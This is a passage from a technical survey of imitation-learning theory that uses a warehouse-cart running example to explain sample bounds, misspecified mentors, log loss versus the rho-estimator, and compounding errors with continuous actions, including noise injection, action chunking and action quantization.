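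Their imitator starts with a prior weight w(π) for each candidate policy and updates the weights by Bayes' rule whenever the mentor acts. At each step, it ranks the candidates by current weight. A candidate is leading if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of all those ranked at or above it, where α is a small number that the designer chooses. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any leading candidate gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the mentor to act.

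Suppose one leading candidate goes north with probability 0.7 and east with probability 0.3, while another goes north with probability 0.6 and east with probability 0.4. The imitator then goes north with probability 0.6, goes east with probability 0.3 and asks the mentor with probability 0.1. If the two candidates were deterministic and disagreed, the imitator would always ask.

This rule makes the imitator cautious in a precise sense. As long as the mentor's policy is among the leading candidates, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the mentor would, because it uses the lowest figure. It therefore never takes an action by itself that the mentor would never take. Cohen and colleagues prove that the mentor's policy stays among the leading candidates for the whole run with probability at least 1 − α/w(π*). They also prove that the questions become rarer over time. If A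 is the number of actions, the sum over all steps of the cubed probability of asking has an expected value of at most

A · (24/w(π*) + 12) / α³.

A similar bound holds for the cubed difference between the imitator's action probabilities and the mentor's, if the mentor's policy stays among the leading candidates.

To keep the risk of losing the mentor's policy below 5%, α must be at most w(π*)/20. The bound on questions then grows with the fourth power of 1/w(π*), so halving the weight multiplies the bound by 16. With four actions and a weight of 1/1,000, the bound is about 8 × 10¹⁷ questions. With separate episodes, the bound grows only with the logarithm of 1/w(π*), so halving the weight adds about seven demonstrations for the cart.

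Part of this difference is real. Suppose there are 1,000 equally weighted deterministic candidates, and each of the 999 wrong ones departs from the mentor's policy at a different single step. An apprentice with a target gap can keep a candidate that is almost always right. The cautious imitator can't, because the one wrong action might be irreversible, so it asks 999 times and eliminates one candidate each time. This imitator's number of questions must therefore grow at least in proportion to 1/w(π*). But it can't exceed 999 for any set of 1,000 equally weighted deterministic candidates, since each question eliminates at least one. The general bound is far higher, and Cohen and colleagues don't know whether the fourth power is necessary when candidates are random.

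They also bound the probability of any bad event that would be unlikely with the mentor in control. This bound is weak for events that are merely rare. With the same numbers and a run of 1,000 steps, it is informative only for events that the mentor would cause with probability below about e^(−92,000,000).

The imitator did far better in a toy test than these figures suggest. The mentor recommends restaurants to three clients of a travel agency, answering four yes-or-no questions for each request, such as whether the place should have a Michelin star. The probability of a "yes" is 1/3, 2/3 or 1 for each of the 12 pairs of client and question, so there are 3¹², or 531,441, candidate mentors. A client leaves if the recommendations clearly don't follow the right probabilities. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, with α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked the mentor an average of about 487 times per run, and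 no client left. Requests arrive at three steps in eight, so it asked for help with about 4% of them. If the candidates start with equal weights, the theoretical bound on the number of times it asks is about 2 × 10⁵⁰.

Learning was quick because each answer gave evidence about four probabilities, so wrong candidates soon lost weight. To use this, Cohen and colleagues suggest letting the mentor act alone for an initial period and treating the updated weights as the new prior. If many candidates disagree with the mentor early on, w(π*) grows exponentially during that period, and the fourth power matters much less. The designer still has to choose α without knowing w(π*), and there is no general method for estimating it.

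## Mentors outside the policy class

The guarantees so far require the mentor's policy to be in the policy class, or at least to have a prior weight above zero. Often it isn't in the class, because the mentor and the apprentice see or move differently. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a self-driving car that may not recognise the hand gestures human drivers respond to, and a humanoid robot that can't copy a person's movements exactly. In such cases, some error remains however many demonstrations the apprentice receives.

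Suppose the apprentice considers only cart policies that respect the 10 groups of squares. The mentor respects the groups too, except that it goes east in square 17 and north in the rest of the loading bay. If the mentor enters square 17 in 2% of episodes, the best policy in the class differs from the mentor in 2% of episodes. It can lose up to 0.02 × 50 = 1 unit of reward, and more demonstrations don't reduce this loss.

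### Mismatch per step and per episode

The apparent severity of a mismatch depends on how we measure it. The older analysis that Foster and colleagues review bounds the value gap, up to a constant, by RH times the error rate per step in the mentor's states. If the mentor passes through square 17 once in each of those episodes, the error rate per step is 0.02/50, or 0.04%, and the bound is 50 × 50 × 0.0004 = 1. If the cart instead gets stuck in square 17 for the whole episode, the error rate per step is 2% and the bound is 50, the entire reward. The probability that an episode contains any disagreement is 2% in both cases, so a bound based on that probability stays at 1.

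The apprentice's loss sometimes does grow by the extra factor of H. In Ross and Bagnell's three-state environment, one demonstration was enough for an apprentice that could represent the mentor's policy. But if every policy in the class takes the wrong first action at least 10% of the time, the apprentice loses at least 5 of the 50 units of reward however many demonstrations it gets, even if its error rate in the mentor's states averages only 0.2% per step.

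The apprentice also has to find the best policy in its class. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) explains that in ordinary supervised learning, picking the rule with the fewest errors on the examples is close to optimal even if no rule is perfect. With deterministic policies, we can apply this to imitation by treating each demonstration as one example and picking the policy that matches the largest number of demonstrations from start to finish. By Chernoff's inequality, a sharper relative of Hoeffding's, about 630 demonstrations are then enough for a gap below 5 with 95% probability. The cart needed about 170 when the mentor respected the groups everywhere.

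### How log loss amplifies mismatch

Log-loss cloning fails in this example. Once the demonstrations include square 17 and another square in the loading bay, every deterministic policy in the class assigns zero probability to some demonstrated action, so they all have infinite loss.

Rohatgi and colleagues show that log loss can also pick the wrong policy when no probability is close to zero. In a warehouse version of their example, 23% of episodes start at a red dock, 0.2% at a blue dock and the rest elsewhere. The mentor drives forwards at every step, except in episodes from the blue dock, where it reverses at every step. The apprentice has two candidate policies:

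- Candidate A acts like the mentor except in episodes from the blue dock, where it reverses with a probability of only 10% at each step.
- Candidate B acts like the mentor except in episodes from the red dock, where it makes a wrong first move 20% of the time.

Candidate A is much better. It goes wrong in 0.2% of episodes, so it loses at most 0.1 units of reward on average, while candidate B goes wrong in 4.6% and can lose 2.3. However, the apprentice compares them by log loss. Each demonstration from the blue dock adds 50 × ln 10, or 115, to A's log loss, while each one from the red dock adds only ln(1/0.8), or 0.22, to B's. Over 1,000 typical demonstrations, the totals are 230 for A and 51 for B, so the apprentice picks B, and more demonstrations make that choice more certain.

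Log loss grows with every unlikely action, but an episode can lose its reward only once. If episodes were twice as long, each blue-dock demonstration would add twice as much to A's log loss. The apprentice would then pick B even if red-dock episodes were twice as common and B lost twice as much reward.

In general, suppose no candidate ever makes an action more than W times less likely than the mentor does. In the example, W is 10. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to constants, log-loss cloning satisfies

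D²(π̂, π*) ≤ log(|Π|/δ)/n + log W · log(1/δ)/n + (H·log W/δ) · (smallest D² in the class).

The last term doesn't shrink with n. The example shows that its factor of H·log W is unavoidable, and if W is unlimited, log loss can pick a useless policy even when an almost perfect one is available.

The factor of 1/δ comes from bad luck in small samples. Suppose one in 2,300 episodes starts at the blue dock, and the apprentice has 115 demonstrations. There is a 5% chance that at least one of them starts there. If one does, it adds 115 to candidate A's loss. The apprentice would then prefer a policy that makes a wrong first move in 20% of all episodes, because those errors add only about 26 to that policy's loss over the whole set.

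The paper shows how to remove 1/δ from the factor. The apprentice divides the demonstrations into about a dozen groups (for δ = 0.05), clones a policy from each of six groups, and uses the rest to choose between the six policies with a more robust test. If the mentor's action probabilities are available, as when a small language model learns from a large one, the apprentice can also deal with a large W by mixing a tiny share of the mentor's probability, 1/(H²n), into each candidate's. With 50 steps and 1,000 demonstrations, an action can then add at most 14.7 more to a candidate's loss than to the mentor's.

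Neither remedy removes the factor of H. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this factor is unavoidable, even with unlimited demonstrations, for any method that chooses the rule for each step in turn using only the mentor's behaviour up to that step. But in their proof, the best policy's squared distance from the mentor's is only 2^−H, or about 10⁻¹⁵ for 50 steps. Multiplying such a small error by 50 makes no practical difference. They leave open whether the factor is also unavoidable for larger mismatches.

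### The ρ-estimator

The robust test is the ρ-estimator, which the statisticians Yannick Baraud and Lucien Birgé developed. It compares every candidate π with every rival π′ by adding up, over the demonstrations,

τ(P_π(demonstration) / P_π′(demonstration)), where τ(x) = (1 − √x) / (1 + √x).

The apprentice picks the candidate whose worst total against any rival is smallest. As with log loss, the transition probabilities cancel, so the apprentice doesn't need to know them. But unlike log loss, τ always lies between −1 and 1, so no single demonstration can have much influence.

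In the example, a demonstration from the blue dock adds 1 instead of 115 to candidate A's total against B. Each demonstration from the red dock subtracts 0.056.

| In 1,000 typical demonstrations | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 230 | 51 |
| Worst total in the ρ-estimator | 0 | 10.8 |
| Most reward lost per episode, on average | 0.1 | 2.3 |

The ρ-estimator therefore picks candidate A. When all candidates are deterministic, τ is −1, 0 or 1, and the method is equivalent to picking the policy that matches the largest number of complete demonstrations.

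Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

D²(π̂, π*) ≤ 68 · (smallest D² in the class) + 272 · log(4|Π|/δ) / n.

The factor of 68 is the same for every episode length. When the mentor's policy is in the class, the bound has the same form as the one for log-loss cloning, with a larger constant. The constants make the bound too loose to be useful for the cart, where a mismatch in one episode in 1,000 allows a gap of 6.8. For a random mentor, the guarantee is weaker still, because the bound on lost reward is proportional to the distance rather than its square.

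### The price in computation

The 10 groups give about a million deterministic policies, and a computer can count the matching demonstrations for each. It can't do this for 4¹⁰⁰ policies or for a neural network. Log loss is easier to minimise because it is a sum over steps. The ρ-estimator depends on the product of all the probabilities in an episode, and computing it also requires a search for the strongest rival.

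Rohatgi and colleagues study a simple kind of language model to find out whether a better algorithm could avoid this problem. The model gives each possible next token a probability proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of known features, with the same d weights at every position. If the text comes from such a model, minimizing log loss quickly finds an approximation whose squared distance from the source is of order d/n, up to logarithmic factors.

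If the source is anything else, they prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a constant factor, or even one that grows like a power of log H, even when there are only two tokens and the algorithm may return a model outside the class. The proof assumes that learning parity with noise is hard. In that problem, each example shows a string of bits and whether a hidden subset of them contains an odd number of ones, but some of the answers are wrong. Cryptographers have based encryption schemes on its difficulty.

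A factor such as √H remains possible. For a vocabulary of two tokens, the paper gives an algorithm that learns K tokens at a time and reduces the factor to order H/K. The algorithm runs in polynomial time for any fixed K, but its running time and the number of samples it needs grow very quickly with K. With K = H^(1/3), the factor is H^(2/3) and the running time is exponential in about H^(2/3).

### When the apprentice knows the dynamics

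An apprentice that can't copy the mentor's actions may still be able to reach the same places. For example, a cart that can't turn as sharply as the mentor's might rejoin the route two squares later. If the apprentice knows the transition probabilities, it can again try to match how often the mentor visits each state and takes each action there.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues analyse an algorithm of this kind, STILE, in tasks where later rewards count for less. For each pair of policies, STILE constructs the test that best tells their visits apart. It then picks the policy whose worst difference from the demonstrations on any of these tests is smallest. With an effective horizon of H and N recorded steps, treated as independent samples, the guarantee is

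value gap ≤ 3H · (smallest visit mismatch in the class) + a term of order H·√(log(|Π|/δ)/N),

where the visit mismatch is the sum of the absolute differences in visit frequency.

The factor of 3 comes from comparing STILE's choice with the best policy in the class. Ignoring sampling error, the best policy differs from the demonstrations by at most the smallest mismatch on every test. STILE's choice also differs from them by at most that much, even on its worst test, so the two policies differ by at most twice the smallest mismatch. The best policy differs from the mentor by the smallest mismatch, so STILE's choice differs from the mentor by at most three times that amount.

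The bound contains only one factor of H because visit frequencies already include the consequences of mistakes. For the cart with the exception in square 17, the mismatch is at most 0.04 and the bound on the lasting error is 6, while the actual loss is at most 1. But STILE is impractical because even the 10 groups give about a trillion ordered pairs of policies.

The paper's limit on computation, which follows from a theorem by Zeyu Jia and colleagues, applies when the apprentice doesn't know the dynamics. It counts questions and trials, not running time. For some class of C policies and some mentor outside it, any algorithm that gets within a quarter of the best value must ask the mentor or try out actions on the order of C times. C can be as large as 2^H, where H is the number of steps, so a 50-step task can require about 10¹⁵ questions or trials. The limit holds even if the mentor reports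 the value of any action in any state and the apprentice sees the rewards.

To avoid this, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues make an assumption about how well the policy class can improve on a policy. They define the error ε_Π as how far the best improvement within the class can fall short of the best possible improvement in the mentor's states, for any candidate reward. Their algorithm, GUITAR, infers a reward and practises from chosen starting states. With unlimited mentor data and enough practice, its remaining gap is at most H·ε_Π. For the cart, ε_Π must therefore be at most 0.1 to guarantee a gap of at most 5, and the bound is uninformative once ε_Π reaches 1. The researchers acknowledge that ε_Π also does not account for whether a policy can recover from its own mistakes.

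The states in which the apprentice starts practising matter too. In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze in which a barrier blocked the mentor's route. Starting in the mentor's states failed, because the robot could never reach some of them. GUITAR was the only interactive method that solved the maze, by starting in states from the best policy the robot could carry out. Having those states made this a favourable test for GUITAR.

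### When the mentor sees more than the apprentice

The policy closest to the mentor's behaviour can be terrible. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) adapts a classic problem with two doors. One hides gold, with a reward of 10, and the other hides a tiger, with a reward of −100. The tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. The mentor knows where it is and always opens the other door. The apprentice doesn't know, but it can listen, for a reward of −1, and hear which door the tiger is behind.

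In the demonstrations, the mentor opens each door half the time. An apprentice that copies this average behaviour opens a door at random, for an expected reward of (10 − 100)/2 = −45, ignoring discounting. If it listened first, it would earn 10 − 1 = 9.

Matching the mentor's episodes more closely doesn't help the apprentice. The random apprentice's squared Hellinger distance from those episodes is 0.59, while an apprentice that listens is at the maximum, 2, because the mentor never listens. If each report were right only 85% of the time, the best plan would be to keep listening until one door led by three reports, which takes about four reports on average, but no demonstration could show the apprentice how long to listen.

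Vuorio and colleagues' remedy is to learn the mentor's goal instead of its behaviour:

1. The apprentice starts with a prior over rewards and updates it from the demonstrations, taking into account that the mentor knew the hidden facts each time.
2. A designer lists the states where exploring is safe and supplies a separate prior for the reward there, since the demonstrations contain no evidence about it.
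3. The apprentice computes the policy with the highest expected reward given its uncertainty about the hidden facts, including the benefit of gathering information.

The first step needs to account for the hidden facts because they affect the mentor's choices. In one of the paper's tests, the mentor's preferred route was closed 90% of the time. An apprentice that ignored this wrongly inferred that the mentor liked the alternative, which carried a penalty.

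The prior on exploration needn't be accurate. If listening is reliable, an apprentice that has correctly learned the values of the gold and the tiger will listen if it thinks the penalty for listening is less than 55. In the experiments, an apprentice that thought the penalty was small listened for longer and found the gold more often, but one that valued listening as highly as the gold never opened a door.

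The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and doesn't depend on the hidden facts. It also needs mentors who act optimally, a simulator that covers the possible situations, and the list of safe states. The researchers ran small tests, in which they gave the apprentice the correct probabilities for the hidden facts. They don't derive how many demonstrations would be enough.

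### When the environment changes

The demonstrations can also come from the wrong environment, even when the mentor's policy is in the class. If the cart never reached square 17 on the dry floor but often does on the wet floor, even unlimited demonstrations from the dry floor don't show what to do there. SeqRejectron, the method of Goel and colleagues described earlier, handles such gaps by stopping as soon as a checking policy disagrees with the apprentice's policy.

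The guarantee is that the apprentice rarely stops on the dry floor, and that its expected cost before stopping on the wet floor is at most slightly higher than the mentor's would be under the same stopping rule. Both parts are necessary, because an apprentice could satisfy the second by always stopping at once, and could satisfy the first by never stopping, which may do great harm.

For the cart with one deterministic rule for all steps, suppose we want 95% confidence that the apprentice stops in at most 10% of dry-floor episodes and loses at most 5 on the wet floor. The theorem gives upper bounds of about 970,000 demonstrations from the dry floor, 4.7 million state recordings from the wet floor and 350 checking policies. The constants are loose, but the bound on demonstrations is far above the 1,420 that are enough when the floor stays the same.

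The theorem doesn't limit how often the apprentice stops on the wet floor. If the two floors differ greatly, the apprentice may stop in almost every episode. Goel and colleagues bound the stopping rate on the wet floor only when the change in the environment is small.

For random mentors, one disagreement means little, so the apprentice adds up the squared Hellinger distances between its action probabilities and those of the checking policies, and stops when a total passes a threshold. Even for a single step, the number of demonstrations must grow at least as fast as 1/ε³, compared with 1/ε² for deterministic mentors, where ε is the target for both the stopping rate and the lost reward. The paper also covers an apprentice that hands control back to the mentor when it stops. The guarantee then includes the rest of the episode, so the apprentice can't often leave the mentor in an unrecoverable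 position.

Goel and colleagues extend the method to deterministic mentors outside the policy class by penalising disagreement with the demonstrations instead of forbidding it. The guarantee weakens as the mismatch between the mentor and the class grows. They measure the mismatch as the probability that the best available policy departs from the mentor during an episode, using the environment where this probability is higher. If the mentor enters square 17 in 2% of episodes on the dry floor but slips into it in 30% on the wet one, the mismatch from the exception there is 30%.

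## Continuous actions

So far the cart has had only four actions, so an apprentice could match the mentor exactly. But a steering angle or the force on a robot's joint can take any value in a range, so the apprentice will almost always miss the mentor's choice by a little. How much these small errors matter depends on whether they grow or die out as the episode continues.

### Why exact agreement is out of reach

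The horizon-independent bound of Foster and colleagues uses the probability that the apprentice and the mentor disagree anywhere in an episode. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows why this measure fails for real-valued actions. Suppose the mentor's action is an unknown function of a state between 0 and 1, with a slope of at most 1, and the apprentice sees its exact value at n random states. The apprentice can learn the function with an error of order 1/n, but in the worst case its chance of predicting the exact value at a new state is zero, however large n is.

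An apprentice that is off by a millionth of a degree then counts as badly as one that steers into the shelves. The probability of a disagreement is 1, so the bound allows the apprentice to lose the whole reward. The squared Hellinger distance has the same problem because it is at its maximum of 2.

Log loss also fails for a deterministic mentor, which puts all its probability on a single action and so has no probability density for the apprentice to fit. Suppose the apprentice describes its action by a bell curve around a predicted value. If the prediction is exactly right, a curve of width 0.001 gives the mentor's action a density of about 400, and one of width 0.000001 gives it about 400,000. By narrowing the curve, the apprentice can make the log loss arbitrarily low with any function that passes through the demonstrated actions, so log loss gives no basis for choosing between such functions.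 If the width is fixed, minimising log loss is equivalent to minimising squared error, which measures the size of the errors but not their consequences.

### A small error that grows

Suppose the cart has to follow the centre line of an aisle. Let x be its distance from the line and u its steering action, and suppose that

next x = 1.2x + u.

Without steering, any deviation x from the line grows by 20% per step. The mentor applies steering u = −1.2x, which returns the cart to the line in one step. But the mentor starts on the line and never leaves it, so every recording shows x = 0 and u = 0, and the apprentice learns not to steer.

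If the apprentice's first action is off by 0.001 and the deviation grows by a factor of 1.2 per step, the deviation 50 steps later is 0.001 × 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9. Halving the first error delays reaching the same deviation by only about four steps. If the error shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, a task 50 steps longer needs 9,100 times as many demonstrations for the same final deviation.

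The recoverability μ is small here because the mentor could correct the error immediately, but that doesn't help an apprentice that has never seen the correction.

### Exponential growth in a stable environment

In the aisle, the environment itself amplifies errors. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that errors can grow exponentially even where deviations die out by themselves. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

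- The environment is deterministic, and the apprentice doesn't know how it responds to actions.
- The environment is stable, both when nobody corrects deviations and when the mentor does.
- The mentor is deterministic. Its action changes smoothly with the state, and the next state changes smoothly with the current state and action.
- The apprentice is "simple". Its action depends only on the current state, its average action changes smoothly with the state, and any randomness it adds is the same in every state.

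Stability has an exact meaning here. For any two runs, there are constants C ≥ 1 and λ < 1 such that

distance between the states at step t + 1 ≤ C·λᵗ·(initial distance) + C·Σ λ^(t−k)·(difference between the actions at step k),

where the sum runs over steps 1 to t. With C = 1 and λ = 0.8, an action error of 0.01 shifts the state by at most about 0.001 ten steps later.

Let ε_n be the smallest action error, up to a constant, that any method can guarantee in the mentor's states after n demonstrations. The theorem gives a family of tasks in which every method that produces a simple apprentice has, for some task, an expected loss of at least

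a constant × min(1.05^H · ε_n, 1/(ML²)),

where L limits how fast the apprentice's average action changes with the state, and M limits how fast that slope changes. The factor 1.05^H is about 11 for 50 steps, 130 for 100 and 17,000 for 200. The result covers inverse reinforcement learning without practice, and even an apprentice that knows the reward.

The proof uses two environments that look identical in the demonstrations. In one, a deviation in the first coordinate of the state would grow on its own, but its link to the second coordinate prevents this. In the other, the deviation flips sign at each step and slowly shrinks. In both, the mentor cancels the second coordinate's effect on the first and also corrects any deviation in the first. The demonstrations show the cancelling, because the second coordinate varies, but not the correction, because the first coordinate stays at zero.

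An apprentice that copies the mentor's cancelling removes the link that kept the first environment stable, so it needs a correction of its own. With the numbers from the researchers' simulations, the apprentice has to remove more than 12.5% of the deviation at each step in the first environment. In the second, the same kind of correction makes the deviation grow if the correction is more than about 3%, so no single smooth rule works in both. An apprentice that did nothing would be stable in both environments, but it wouldn't be imitating the mentor.

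In a four-dimensional version of this task, Simchowitz and colleagues trained apprentices on 8,192 demonstrations and tested them for up to 32 steps. As apprentices trained by ordinary cloning with squared error, their error on held-out demonstrations fell while their deviation in actual runs rose. Random actions did better than every learned policy because their effects died out.

An apprentice that knew the environment could restrict itself to policies under which deviations shrink over time. Its loss would then be at most C(2 + L)/(1 − λ) times its total action error along the mentor's episodes. With C = L = 1 and λ = 0.8, this factor is 15 for any episode length.

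If the environment is stable only with the mentor in control, the lower bound grows as 2^H. This bound applies to every apprentice that has only ordinary demonstrations, even if it uses randomness or memory. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.001 grows to the maximum loss within 10 steps. For a task of 50 steps, the proof needs a state with at least 37 dimensions.

This is consistent with the horizon-independent bound. An apprentice that rarely disagrees with the mentor still loses little, but here the apprentice disagrees all the time. If the policy class were finite and contained the mentor's policy, the apprentice could eventually identify that policy exactly, but the family in the proof has infinitely many possible mentors. Replacing them with a finite list of approximations leaves a small action error, which the environment can amplify. The theorem is also about the worst case. A task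 with continuous actions can be easier, as in the Walker2d experiment, where longer episodes did no harm.

### Adding noise to the demonstrations

In the aisle, one push to the cart would have been enough for the apprentice to learn how to correct deviations. If something knocks the cart 0.1 off the line, the mentor steers by −0.12, and the recording includes that correction.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* analyses this remedy. The mentor chooses an action, the equipment adds a random disturbance before carrying it out, and the recording keeps the action that the mentor intended. Half of the demonstrations have noise of size σ and half have none. The environment may be unstable by itself, but it must be stable with the mentor in control, and the environment and the policies must be smooth. If σ is below a limit set by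 that smoothness, then

total squared deviation ≤ a constant × (H/σ²) × (squared action error on the demonstrations).

The deviation therefore grows in proportion to the length of the task instead of exponentially. The noise does not need to cover every direction evenly, because it pushes the state furthest in the directions where errors grow fastest, which are the ones the apprentice most needs to learn about.

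The undisturbed demonstrations also matter, because when the state has many dimensions, random noise almost never leaves it very close to the mentor's normal path. An apprentice could therefore fit all the noisy recordings perfectly and still act wrongly on the path itself.

The experiments used two simulated runners, HalfCheetah and Humanoid, in episodes of 300 steps. On HalfCheetah, cloning from noisy demonstrations did about as well as DAgger, although the researchers collected all the data before training. The largest noise changed each joint's action by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. Performance collapsed when the disturbed actions were recorded instead of the intended ones. The share of noisy demonstrations made little difference once there were enough of them.

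Asking the mentor during practice also reveals corrections, as *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* (2026) shows for controlling a plasma, a gas of charged particles. The error of a cloned plasma controller can grow exponentially with time, but the paper proves that the growth is only polynomial if the controller has a low error in the states it reaches itself.

### Predicting several actions at once

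Most modern robot policies use action chunking, which means predicting a sequence of actions from one observation and carrying out several of them before taking another observation. This can stop errors from growing if the environment is stable on its own.

For example, suppose that when the cart doesn't steer, its deviation x from the line shrinks to 0.8x at each step. The apprentice wrongly believes that the cart also switches to the other side of the line, ending up at −0.8x, so it steers by 0.4x and expects to reach −0.4x. The cart actually ends up at 0.8x + 0.4x = 1.2x. If the apprentice looks at every step, it repeats this mistake each time, and a deviation of 0.001 again grows to about 9 after 50 steps.

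If it instead plans two actions at a time, it steers by 0.4x, assumes that the cart is at −0.4x, and then steers by −0.16x. The true deviation after both steps is 0.8 × 1.2x − 0.16x = 0.8x. The deviation shrinks by a fifth with every two-step chunk, so an initial deviation of 0.001 falls below 0.000004 after 50 steps.

The general theorem in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection* assumes that the apprentice's policy is stable in some imagined environment, which need not resemble the real one. If the chunks are also long enough, the total squared deviation is at most a constant times the squared action error, however long the task is. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the constants that describe the environment and the policies.

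The paper tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to hang up a tool, with 100 demonstrations from a deterministic mentor. Executing slightly longer chunks of actions greatly increased the success rate, while predicting more actions without executing them helped much less. Very long chunks did worse, since executing 32 actions took about a second and a half without a new observation. The arm's actions were target positions, which a fast low-level controller tracked, and this tends to make the environment stable. HalfCheetah has no such controller, and chunking badly hurt performance there.

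Stability may not be the main reason that chunking helps on real tasks. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) compared chunking with a delayed policy on 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. A delayed policy chooses one action at every step but bases it on an old observation. It succeeded at least as often as chunking, so making fewer decisions can't explain the benefit. The human's action was also easiest to predict from the observation ten steps earlier, which suggests that people react with a lag.

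Lazzati and colleagues agree that using older observations reduces compounding errors. They found that predicting chunks of actions has a further benefit in some settings, because the policy learns how actions relate to observations of many different ages and behaves like an ensemble of models. Choosing the delay between observation and action at random at each step matched chunking in all their simulated and real tests.

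*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) tests the theorem's main condition directly on 12 simulated manipulation tasks. The method adds a small error to one action, replays the rest of the sequence unchanged and measures whether the deviation grows. Most states showed no clear trend, but among those that did, growth was more common than shrinkage. Giving the policy a new observation at every step rarely turned growth into clear shrinkage. The growth was modest. In human demonstrations of two tasks, the median rates correspond to increases of about 24% and 50% over 24 steps, whereas the deviation in the aisle would grow 80-fold. Growth was fastest just after the error, so measurements over a few steps exaggerate the long-term effect.

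### Random policies that hedge

The exponential lower bound for stable environments doesn't apply if the apprentice's randomness depends on the state. Suppose a deviation of x from the line in the aisle becomes either 1.2x or −1.2x at each step, and the apprentice doesn't know which. Any smooth rule fails in one of the two cases. But an apprentice that tosses a coin to choose between steering by 1.2x and −1.2x has an even chance of returning to the line at each step, and it stays there once it does.

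Each time the coin comes up wrong, the deviation grows by a factor of 2.4. A deviation of 0.001 exceeds 1 only after eight wrong tosses in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 256. If the loss is capped at 1, the expected loss at any step is therefore at most about 0.004. A smooth rule that fails reaches the maximum loss of 1 within 38 steps.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that hedging with randomness has limits. For a broad class of random policies with smooth average actions, a version of the loss that gives more weight to large deviations must either grow exponentially or shrink more slowly with n than the action error does. An apprentice can also hedge without randomness by alternating between the two corrections, which returns it to the line within two steps. An apprentice with a memory can work out the right correction from its first steps.

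Diffusion policies can represent this kind of randomness, and in the four-dimensional task they did better than ordinary cloning. Adding chunks of four or eight actions improved them further. It is less clear that they hedge in practice, because those that Lazzati and colleagues trained showed little sign of choosing between distinct actions.

### Rounding actions to a grid

An engineer can also make the actions discrete. Dividing a steering range from −1 to 1 into 500 equal bins gives 500 possible actions, each within 0.002 of the values it replaces. The learner can then match the mentor's rounded action exactly, and log loss works as before. However, more demonstrations can't remove the rounding error ε_q.

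*Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* bounds the combined effect. For a mentor whose rounded actions are random and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the value gap is, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to constants, at most

H·√(log(|Π|/δ)/n) + H²·ε_q.

The first term is the usual sampling error. The second arises because rounding each action shifts later states by an amount of order ε_q. At each shifted state, the apprentice has a chance of the same order of picking a different action than it would have on the mentor's path. Over H steps, these chances add up to order H·ε_q, and each departure can reduce the total reward by up to H.

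The bound requires the effects of action errors to fade exponentially along the mentor's episodes, rewards to change gradually with the state and action, and the policy class to contain the mentor's rounded policy. For every policy in the class, action probabilities at two states must also differ by at most a constant times the distance between the states. This strong smoothness condition excludes deterministic policies whose actions vary continuously with the state, since two nearby states almost always have different exact actions. This exclusion is how the paper reconciles its bound with the exponential growth that Simchowitz and colleagues found.

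For a cart with H = 50 and a target gap of 5, the second term limits the rounding error to at most 0.002, ignoring constants, which takes about 500 bins. Using ten times as many bins requires relatively few extra demonstrations, because it adds only 2.3 to log|Π| for each state in a table.

For deterministic mentors, the sampling term improves to H·log(|Π|/δ)/n, and smoothness only needs to hold up to action differences of a few rounding errors. The H² part of the rounding error disappears if the mentor reacts weakly enough to deviations. Roughly, if an action error of 0.01 can shift the state by 0.02, that shift must change the mentor's action by less than 0.01.

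The rounding method also matters. Instead of using equal bins, some systems learn a set of representative actions from the demonstrations. The average rounding error on the mentor's data can then be tiny, but similar actions outside that data can be rounded to very different ones. The paper constructs a stable environment in which such a policy loses a fixed share of the total reward, even with unlimited demonstrations and an arbitrarily small average rounding error.

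Another method avoids the smoothness condition and reduces the rounding term to H·ε_q, so about 10 bins would be enough for the cart. The apprentice learns a model of the environment along with the policy, simulates a whole episode from the starting state, and carries out the resulting actions without observing the real states along the way. This is chunking with the whole task as one chunk. The method still needs a stable environment, and the sampling term now includes the size of the model class, which may be large.

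The paper also proves a limit for an apprentice that has rounded data and learns the rule for each step only from the recordings up to that step. Such an apprentice can't in general do better than order H·(1/n + ε_q) with a deterministic mentor, or H·(1/√n + ε_q) with a random one. The method with the learned model therefore has the best possible dependence on the rounding error. It remains open whether cloning without a model can also avoid the H² term for random mentors.
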